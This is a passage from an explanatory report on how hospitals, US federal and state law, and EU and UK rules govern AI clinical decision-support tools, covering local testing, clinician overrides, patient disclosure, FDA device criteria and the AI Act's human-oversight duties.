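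Other bodies have different audiences. The American Medical Association's policies commit it to lobby for certain rules but do not bind doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license US doctors. It cannot discipline anyone, but its member boards can, and they may adopt its advice. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text, is advice to governments, developers and healthcare providers. In the United Kingdom, the seven recommendations by Lawton and colleagues come from a research project, Shared CAIRE, and have no official force.

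### Choosing a tool

A hospital considering the sepsis alarm from the earlier example first needs to decide who is responsible for the choice. The AMA's eight-step toolkit for hospitals, outlined in *Implement health AI?*, begins by making an executive accountable. The Joint Commission and CHAI want someone with technical expertise to lead the work, and they want the hospital's board to receive regular updates. They accept that an existing committee can do this work.

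The guidelines tell hospitals to ask the company supplying an AI tool how it tested the tool for its intended use, which patient groups it included when checking the tool for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) publishes a standard form, called a model card, for the answers.

Companies that make AI tools may have little trial evidence to report. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial. The paper also reports that more than 90% of physicians want information about a tool's efficacy, its performance and how its makers manage bias.

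CHAI's slides *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) also offer hospitals a way to rate a tool's risk. Hospitals consider, among other things, how directly the tool affects patients, how hard its output is to monitor, and how much time there is to intervene if it is wrong. On one of these measures, a tool counts as low risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. That seems too generous, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment reviewed every suggestion and still failed to catch many of the wrong ones. A hospital should ask for evidence that the reviewers catch the tool's errors.

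### Information or recommendations?

The hospital also has to choose whether the tool will give doctors information, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, or recommend an action, such as starting antibiotics. Lawton and colleagues recommend that tools only provide information until the UK reforms its product liability law, because they think clinicians would otherwise take the blame for bad recommendations.

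Their other reasons come from the simulated consultations, in which clinicians generally preferred the version that showed relevant facts and risks without recommending a treatment. They said having the numbers in front of them saved time and helped them explain the options to patients. Recommendations often seemed too simple for the case, and clinicians could not tell whether they accounted for what the patient wanted. One obstetric specialist complained that the tool had left out a woman's trauma from her previous delivery. Some clinicians also wanted to check the reasoning behind a recommendation, which added to their work.

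These are good reasons to test information-only designs, but a weak basis for a general rule. The study was small, used mock tools and covered two decisions in British hospitals. It is also better evidence of what clinicians liked than of which design led to the best decisions. Information can also put pressure on a clinician. For example, a tool that shows a 1% risk of a clot comes close to recommending discharge. One diabetes specialist who disagreed with the version that made no recommendation described feeling guilty, as if the tool had exposed a gap in their knowledge.

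American organizations do not share this objection to recommendations. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept tools that "inform or drive" clinical decisions, and advise hospitals to check them more often than administrative software. The AMA wants doctors to be able to see the evidence behind a recommendation. Under policies adopted in June 2026, it will work with developers and regulators on standards for showing that evidence, which could include how strong it is (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

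Grading the strength of evidence could help a doctor who would otherwise weigh a small study as heavily as a large trial. But strong evidence may not apply to a particular patient. Citations seem to have misled some of the dermatology physicians, so developers should test whether evidence grades also mislead doctors.

### Testing the tool on local patients

CHAI advises hospitals to begin with a *silent evaluation*, in which the tool runs on current patients but the staff caring for them do not see its output. The hospital can then check the sepsis alarms against which patients turned out to have sepsis, without a false alarm putting anyone at risk.

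A silent evaluation cannot show how clinicians will respond to the alarms. CHAI therefore recommends a small pilot next, followed by wider use if the pilot goes well. Li and colleagues propose that the hospital decide before the test who sees what first, which cases go to a clinician, and what should prompt a clinician to override the tool. They would then judge the clinician and tool as a team, measuring errors, workload, and how often clinicians accept, edit or override the output.

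The test also has to cover where the tool's output will appear. In the AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, a clinician recalls seeing an AI assessment of a child that she knew was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and somebody had forgotten to restrict its output to adults. An accuracy test on adults would not have revealed that the output also appeared for children.

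### Training the staff

The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to train clinicians on each tool they use, including its limitations, and to consider teaching all staff the basics of AI. In its later slides for community health centres, CHAI calls training for specific uses a "must have" and general AI literacy "nice to have".

Lawton and colleagues say the companies that make the tools should train clinicians to use them. Clinicians need to know what a tool is for, where its developers tested it, which patients were missing from its training data, and what threshold it uses. Hospitals should give them protected time to learn this. The company knows the most about its product but has a reason to present it favourably, so the hospital should add the results of its own tests to the training.

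Neither document sets a standard for what a clinician must be able to do after training, even though the trial in Pakistan showed that doctors trained in AI can still miss wrong advice. A hospital could collect the tool's real mistakes during its silent evaluation, and then check whether trained clinicians notice them.

### Overriding the tool

None of the seven parts of the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance deals with disagreement between a clinician and a tool. CHAI's later playbooks do include clinician override, and CHAI tells hospitals in its slides to define "override paths", but each hospital has to decide what these should be.

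Lawton and colleagues say that hospitals should not expect clinicians to defer to a tool as if it were a senior colleague, and should tell them how to handle disagreements with it. They cite a survey of 929 British doctors in which 54% said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. The specialists in the simulations were less comfortable when they disagreed with the tool, and one said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

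The Federation of State Medical Boards says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that doctors who follow an AI's advice should be prepared to explain why, and that doctors who depart from it should also document their reasons. This is reasonable for the physician who orders a scan because of a swollen calf, since she needs to write only one sentence. But a doctor who correctly dismissed all 98 false sepsis alarms would have to write 98 explanations. If following the tool requires no note, a busy doctor has a reason to follow it even when she has doubts. A hospital could avoid this by asking for a short reason whether doctors follow the tool or not, and only for decisions that could seriously harm the patient.

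The AMA is mainly concerned about tools that act without a doctor. In June 2026 its delegates voted to lobby for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician". Depending on how lawmakers interpreted this, it could prevent a hospital from letting AI settle the clearest cases alone. The AMA represents doctors, who have a professional interest in keeping these decisions, but there is also little clinical evidence yet that full delegation is safe. The Swedish screening trial did not test this, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

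### Telling patients

The Joint Commission and CHAI say hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. The AMA calls for appropriate disclosure and documentation when AI directly affects care or medical decisions, according to Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles*.

Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians decide whether to tell patients about AI use, with guidance from regulators and hospitals. They point out that doctors already use many other tools without mentioning them, and that patients could worry if they hear that their doctor and an AI disagreed. They also want patients to receive information about their rights.

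The American bodies also leave room for judgment, which narrows the practical difference. But they start from the position that patients should know when AI directly affects their care, whereas Lawton and colleagues let the clinician decide case by case.

Disclosing the use of AI may make patients trust their doctors less. Hekler and Buettner cite a study by Riedl and colleagues in which people trusted AI-assisted physicians less than physicians working alone, and were less willing to share information with them or follow their advice. They also cite a survey of 11,004 US adults in which 60% were uncomfortable with healthcare providers relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. But this discomfort also suggests that many patients would want to know, so it is a poor reason not to tell them. The case for telling them is stronger when the tool changed the decision than when it only confirmed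 the doctor's plan.

### Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal

A tool's accuracy can change after a hospital adopts it, so the Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to keep testing their tools, and to test those closest to decisions about care more often. They also want the hospital and the vendor to agree in the contract on who does the testing, and the vendor to tell the hospital about updates that might require an extra check.

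These guidelines don't say how often to check the tools. But the AMA wants the tools that insurers use to review claims audited at least once a year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change significantly. Hospitals could reasonably apply the same rule to their own tools.

Hospitals also need to monitor what clinicians do with the advice. Override rates alone don't show whether clinicians were right to accept or reject it, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer flagged clots, so the hospital would have to follow up a sample of accepted and rejected alarms.

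The Joint Commission and CHAI want staff to record problems with AI tools, such as an unsafe recommendation, biased output, or a sharp fall in accuracy after an update, in the hospital's ordinary incident system. They then want hospitals to share the details confidentially with an independent organisation so that others can learn from them. Sharing would be voluntary, partly because the two bodies want to avoid new regulation that might hold back innovation.

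Voluntary reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. They are also likely to miss errors of omission. If a tool gives no alarm and the doctor overlooks a patient's sepsis, the staff may record a missed diagnosis without mentioning the tool. For large multimodal models, the World Health Organization goes further and recommends that governments require independent audits once a model is in large-scale use, with published results broken down by user group.

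The 2025 guidance covers withdrawal in the least detail. It mentions "lifecycle management" but doesn't explain how to retire a tool. Newer documents partly fill this gap. CHAI tells hospitals to set criteria for withdrawing a tool, and the *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from a US healthcare industry group called the Health Sector Coordinating Council, includes the end of a tool's life as one of its six main phases.

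The best time to set the criteria for switching a tool off is before it goes live, when nobody depends on it. The hospital might decide, for example, to switch the sepsis alarm off if, for three months, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. It would also need a plan for the staff, who may have become less used to looking for sepsis themselves.

### Standards for research on AI tools

Hospitals can judge a tool better if researchers report how people used it. Three standards cover different stages of this research.

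| Standard | Stage | What it adds about the people using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early evaluation with real patients | Who the users were, how they learned to use the tool, how easy it was to use, and when and why they departed from its advice |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | What skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors occurred |
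| FUTURE-AI (2025) | The tool's whole life, from design to monitoring | What users need, how they will oversee the tool, what training they get, and whether it works for them in practice |

DECIDE-AI is meant for small studies run before a large trial, while developers can still fix problems. These studies can reveal faults that a test of the model's accuracy would miss, such as the repeated red alerts in Penda's early software.

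CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. These include how clinicians used the AI tool's output, which can help explain a disappointing result such as the Kenyan trial's.

These two standards cover what researchers should report, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a useless tool. FUTURE-AI gives advice on building and running the tool. An international group of 117 experts agreed on its 30 recommendations, which cover topics including fairness, usability and robustness. Their agreement is a reasonable starting point, but it does not show that tools built this way lead to better decisions.

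### How many hospitals test their tools?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that made their electronic record system. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models.

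These figures are three years old, and testing has probably become more common since. They are also self-reported and give little indication of how good the tests were, since a hospital that checked one model on a few dozen patients could answer yes.

CHAI acknowledges that community health centres often have limited IT, small compliance teams and little power to negotiate with companies. In *AI Governance*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement also says practical guidance is scarce for organisations without a dedicated AI team.

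Even with enough money and staff, a small hospital may have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. Suppose it tests the sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis, and the alarm catches 16. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the hospital can't tell whether the alarm misses nearly half of all cases or hardly any. A large hospital with 200 sepsis cases and the same measured sensitivity would get a range of about 74% to 85%.

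The small hospital would learn much more about false alarms. With 980 patients who do not have sepsis, it could estimate the specificity to within about two percentage points. Testing for bias would be nearly impossible, though. If a tenth of the patients with sepsis belonged to a particular ethnic group, the test would include only two patients with sepsis from that group.

Small hospitals could pool their results with others that use the same tool. CHAI suggests sharing services with similar organisations, and the Joint Commission and CHAI also allow hospitals to get monitoring help from the company that makes the tool. Pooling seems better where possible, since a company that checks its own product has a reason to overlook its faults. Each hospital would still need a basic local check, because pooling would not reveal a problem that affects only one hospital, such as a laboratory that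 records results in different units.

### Does following the guidance improve decisions?

No study appears to have compared clinicians' decisions in hospitals that do and don't follow this guidance. The Joint Commission's certification is too new to allow such a comparison. Hackensack Meridian Health announced the first award to a US health network only in July 2026 (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

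Some evidence supports individual parts of the guidance. Local testing at the University of Michigan showed the weakness of the Epic sepsis model. Coaching and feedback seem to have helped Penda's officers act on red alerts, but Penda also made the software faster, so we can't tell which change mattered.

A health system with many hospitals could run a better test by introducing training and override rules at randomly chosen times across its hospitals, much as the Saudi researchers did with their sepsis alert. It could measure how often clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice before and after the change.

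## What does United States law require?

United States law regulates the makers of decision-support tools more closely than the clinicians who use them. The FDA regulates some tools as medical devices, and companies often have to show that these are safe and effective before selling them. It does not regulate many other tools. Separate federal rules cover what companies disclose about tools in electronic health records and prohibit hospitals from discriminating through the tools they use. Some states also require clinicians to review an AI's output or tell patients about it. These laws give clinicians almost no guidance on when to accept a tool's advice.

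### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
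2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A drug-interaction alert can meet all four criteria if the doctor can see where the warning comes from. Software that marks possible lesions on a mammogram fails criterion 1 because it analyzes an image. An LLM that lists possible diagnoses from a typed description uses no image or signal, so its status depends mainly on whether its information comes from accepted medical sources and whether the doctor can check its advice. Software that advises patients directly is a device because criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals,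 although the FDA does not regulate some patient software under other policies.

In its guidance, the FDA explains how it interprets the criteria. Companies can take a different approach as long as they comply with the statute. The government can bring a type of software back under device regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

### Small changes that turn software into a regulated device

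The FDA's guidance pairs software that the agency does not intend to regulate with similar software that it does. In slides for a March 2026 webinar, two FDA officials identify the criterion that each regulated version fails (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Version it regulates | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours | 4 |
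| Summarises a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | 1 |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data (how a sample interacts with light) | 1 |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements | 4 |

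The cardiovascular tool uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high long-term risk has time to consider how the software reached its estimate, but she probably doesn't have that time if the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow. The FDA regulates only the urgent version, even though both versions could use much the same data and calculation.

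In the radiology example, the software drafts a summary that can include a specific diagnosis based on guidelines, and the radiologist reviews and finalises it. If she wrote the findings herself, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate the software. If the software found the abnormalities in the image, it is a regulated device, even if the reports are identical. This distinction is sensible because in the first case a radiologist has already looked at the image without the software's help.

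The line between medical information and a pattern is less clear, and the FDA acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it fails criterion 1. In the FDA's examples, hourly pulse and oxygen measurements are also a pattern, but the average number of steps a patient with lung disease walks per day is not.

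### One recommendation or several

The FDA reads criterion 3 as covering software that gives clinicians options without directing their judgment. Software that lists treatments meets the criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment does not.

Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said that it will exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. The policy covers all the tools in the left-hand column of the table. The FDA could change the policy later, and a tool's coverage under it does not mean that anyone at the agency has tested the tool.

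KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion article on a website for doctors, criticizes the FDA for declining to define "clinically appropriate", which left developers to decide when a single recommendation is justified. The FDA's examples suggest a loose reading. More than one antibiotic is often suitable for an infection, and doctors could reasonably disagree about the back-pain tool's choice between conservative treatment and referral to a surgeon. The LLM-style differential diagnosis example is stricter, since it allows a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

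Criterion 3 also assumes that a list leaves clinicians freer to use their own judgment than a single answer does. There is reason to doubt this, given the radiologists who relied on the first diagnosis in an LLM's ranked list.

### What a clinician needs to review the advice

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the developer provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

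- *Purpose:* what the tool is for, who should use it, and for which patients.
- *Inputs:* what data the tool needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant, and how good they have to be.
- *Development and validation:* a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom the tool is untested or its accuracy varies.
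- *The individual patient:* the facts that bear on the recommendation and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling identifies the users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent. The software is still a device, for several reasons. The developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the records. The developer also doesn't give details such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density, or show that the test cases were separate from those used to build the software. And the clinician can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

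A developer could fix all of this without improving the software's accuracy. Criterion 4 concerns what the clinician can review, so a poorly labelled tool may be a device even if it is more accurate than a fully labelled one that is not. A developer can fairly easily describe the data and tests behind an opaque model, but showing how the model reached its advice for a particular patient is harder. The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. It is disputed whether clinicians can do much with this information.

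Labelling cannot make a tool meet criterion 4 if the tool supports a critical, urgent decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The sepsis alarm from the earlier example therefore fails criterion 4, and it also fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output. This would be true whether or not the alarm used machine learning, so the simple rule-based alert in the Saudi trial would probably be a device in the United States too.

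### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022, after drafts in 2017 and 2019. It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and published a corrected version on 29 January, which is now in effect.

On 6 January, the FDA introduced enforcement discretion for tools that give a single recommendation when only one is appropriate, and it stopped treating urgency as a reason for failing criterion 3. The later correction only removed references to urgent decisions that the FDA had mistakenly left in its discussion of that criterion.

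In 2022, the FDA also discussed automation bias under criterion 3. The new guidance moved the concept to criterion 4, though some law firms' notes say that the agency dropped it. The FDA still says that people over-rely on software more when they have to act urgently, because they have less time to consider other information. A company that believed the notes might wrongly conclude that it could sell a sepsis alarm without FDA review. The new policy mainly benefits companies whose software gives a single recommendation for a decision that can wait.

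### Changing a model after the FDA has reviewed it

A company that sells a regulated AI tool will probably want to retrain it as new data arrive, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. If the FDA authorises a *predetermined change control plan*, the company can make the changes it covers without another submission. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

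The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

Suppose the company behind the sepsis alarm plans to retrain it every year. Its plan might require each new version to have at least 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on records it was not trained on. The next version reaches 85% sensitivity but only 88% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, it would catch one more case than the current version and raise about 20 more false alarms. Some hospitals might welcome that trade-off, but the plan doesn't allow it, so the company would probably need to go back to the FDA. It would also need a new submission to turn the sepsis alarm into a stroke alarm, because that would change what the device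 is for.

These plans work best when the device maker controls the model. Many new tools run on an LLM from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It has also suggested that LLM developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency. Device makers could cite that information, with the developer's permission, when they apply to sell a product.

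A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would go further and give the FDA authority to review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft has not yet been introduced in Congress, and its sponsor is taking comments until 1 December 2026.

### Testing generative AI like a clinician

The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI. In another article, it reports that no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Such devices may reach the market soon. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft radiology reports from chest X-rays for a physician to review. In 2026 the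 FDA gave both a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with questions for companies, clinicians and the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. The FDA left open whether it could carry out the paper's ideas under its existing legal powers. Another law firm's article, Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, says these ideas would almost certainly require new legislation.

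The FDA suggests judging a tool's risk on two scales. The first runs from providing information to acting on its own, and the second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. An LLM that gives a risk score would rank lower on the first scale than one that strongly urges a particular action, and an LLM that ordered the treatment itself would rank higher still. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how these scales fit with its existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. The FDA also does not say which generative AI tools are devices, which many companies need to know before anything else.

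The FDA's most novel idea is to compare testing an LLM with assessing a doctor. People can ask an LLM almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time. DHInsights reports that the FDA says "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". Medical schools can't test students on every patient they will meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills and then supervise the students in practice.

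Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how this could work for a device. The developer would start with *benchmarking*, which involves no patients and tests the device's medical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with new situations. The developer would then need *clinical confirmation*, which is evidence that the device works in real or realistic conditions. The evidence could come from past patients' records, actors playing patients, or running the device silently alongside normal care. For some devices, the FDA might require a randomised trial.

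A sample of cases can miss rare but dangerous errors. If a device makes no dangerous errors in 500 test cases, the true rate of such errors could still be about 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000 uses. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Accepting more uncertainty could get useful tools to patients sooner, but some patients would bear the risk of errors that a larger trial would have found.

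Bakul Patel, a regulatory director at Google, and the health policy scholar David Blumenthal similarly propose overseeing generative AI much as society prepares, evaluates and supervises doctors throughout their careers, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. Google has a commercial interest in how the FDA regulates these tools, but the argument that nobody can test every conversation is sound.

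The comparison with doctors has limits. An update can suddenly change a model, whereas a doctor who passes an exam doesn't change that quickly. Testing a tool by itself is also not enough if it is meant to support clinicians, so the clinical confirmation stage should measure what clinicians decide with and without it.

### How doctors, patients and companies responded

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

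The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Few other commenters would object to that position, and it does not specify how much evidence a company should need before selling a tool.

Other provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Robert Califf gave this position some support when, as FDA commissioner, he said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, MedTech Dive reported. But a company can't know in advance how its tool will perform on every hospital's patients and equipment, so these points are a better argument for making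 companies help with local tests than for leaving hospitals out of them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales of risk but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that is not legally a device. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and LLM developers, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

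In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after they go on sale, patients wanted stronger reporting requirements, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA has not said when it will decide. Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA centre that wrote the paper, has said the goal is formal guidance. Covington thinks this could take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance documents only years later.

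### Transparency rules for electronic health records

A hospital may get a predictive tool as part of its electronic health record system, whether or not the FDA treats the tool as a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a separate federal office, certifies these systems. Companies don't have to get their systems certified, but most hospitals need a certified system to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

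Since January 2025, a rule that ONC issued in 2024 has required companies with certified systems to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in tests on outside data. Companies must also manage each tool's risks and publish a summary of how they do so. The rule covers tools that learned from training data, so it can apply to an LLM as well as to a sepsis score.

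The disclosures might have alerted hospitals sooner to the weakness of the original Epic sepsis model. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy, and a company can comply by stating that nobody has tested a tool externally. If a hospital adds a tool from another supplier, the company that makes the hospital's health record software must provide a place to record the same information, but does not have to obtain it.

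In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these disclosure requirements, which it calls "model cards", as part of a broader plan to reduce the burden on software companies. The proposal does not change companies' duties unless ONC makes it final. Hospitals that depend on the disclosures should follow the proposal, and could write the same requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

### Discrimination through decision tools

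Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation bars hospitals from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of *patient care decision support tools*. The term covers paper charts and simple formulas as well as AI.

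Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The regulation does not ban such inputs. Age, for example, strongly predicts many diseases, and leaving it out of a tool could harm older patients.

Using race is more contentious. Laboratories long used a formula for kidney function that gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same blood test result. As a result, some Black patients may have waited longer for specialist care or a place on a transplant list. A hospital that still used such a formula would have to identify it and could switch to one that doesn't use race.

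The duty to look for these tools is narrower than the ban. For example, a tool might leave out race but use past spending on a patient's care. Spending can be lower for people who have had trouble getting treatment, so the tool could underestimate how ill they are. The hospital would not have to look for this tool, but it could still break the law by using it in a discriminatory way.

Whether a hospital's effort is reasonable depends partly on its size and resources, and on what the developer told it about possible bias. This is fair to small hospitals, many of which have too few patients to measure bias themselves, but it also makes them rely more on the developer's information. If ONC removes its disclosure requirements, that information may be harder to get.

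### State laws on review and disclosure

States license clinicians, so they can regulate the use of AI more directly than the FDA does. Their laws differ in what they cover.

Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. No notice is needed if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message first. This gives clinicians a reason to check the AI's work, but a hospital could also avoid the notice by having a busy doctor approve each draft at a glance.

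A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they act within the scope of their licence and review the records that the AI creates. They must also tell their patients that they use it. A doctor who asks an LLM for possible diagnoses and then explains her conclusion to the patient in person would have to disclose the AI in Texas, but not under the California law, because the AI did not write to the patient.

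Illinois has gone furthest in restricting AI, though only for mental health. Since August 2025, it has banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. A licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan but has to review and approve the plan. The therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even under supervision.

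## What do European Union and United Kingdom rules require?

European Union law regulates a diagnostic tool both as a medical device and as an AI system. From August 2028, it will require hospitals to appoint competent people to oversee such tools, but it doesn't define competence or specify when these people should overrule a tool. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies mainly on older device law, which the government has promised to reform.

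### How the EU classifies decision software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease in individual patients. This definition covers some tools that American law leaves out. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under an earlier version of the law that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

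Rule 11 of the Regulation sorts software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, where makers can usually certify their own products. An independent organisation called a *notified body* has to assess products in the higher classes before they go on sale.

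Read literally, Rule 11 could put nearly every diagnostic tool in class III, because a wrong diagnosis of almost any illness can occasionally kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on how to apply the Regulation, therefore also considers how much the software influences the decision. Its guidance includes this grid as an illustration:

| Patient's situation | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software diagnoses or treats |
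|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Suppose a company sells an LLM that lists possible diagnoses for emergency patients, such as the 70-year-old with fever, confusion and low blood pressure. The LLM is a medical device because the company sells it for diagnosis. The patient may have sepsis, so the situation is critical. The list helps the doctor reach a diagnosis but doesn't make one, so the software drives care and probably belongs in class IIb. A notified body could argue for class III if doctors tended to adopt the first diagnosis on the list, as many radiologists did in the experiment with ranked lists. A version for mild rashes would be in class IIa. All three classes require outside assessment.

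A general-purpose chatbot could produce the same list without being a medical device, if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis. A doctor who asks it about the same patient then lacks the assurance that device assessment provides. This gap is large because many clinicians who use AI rely on general-purpose products.

### When the AI Act applies as well

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if EU product law covers it and requires an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that this makes AI medical devices automatically high-risk, except for a narrow group that makers can certify themselves. The emergency LLM is therefore high-risk. The chatbot usually isn't, although its maker may have other duties under the Act.

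If a hospital adapted the chatbot for diagnosis, the Act would treat the hospital as the system's *provider*, with the same duties as a company that makes a high-risk tool. The original company would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do this with a line in its terms of use, which would leave the hospital to prove the safety of a model it didn't build.

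### What the company and the hospital have to do

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the data it needs, and known circumstances in which it could be dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also show how well it works for particular groups of patients. A hospital would learn the sepsis alarm's sensitivity and specificity from these instructions, but not how many of the alarms on its own wards would be correct.

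Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
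- stop the system safely.

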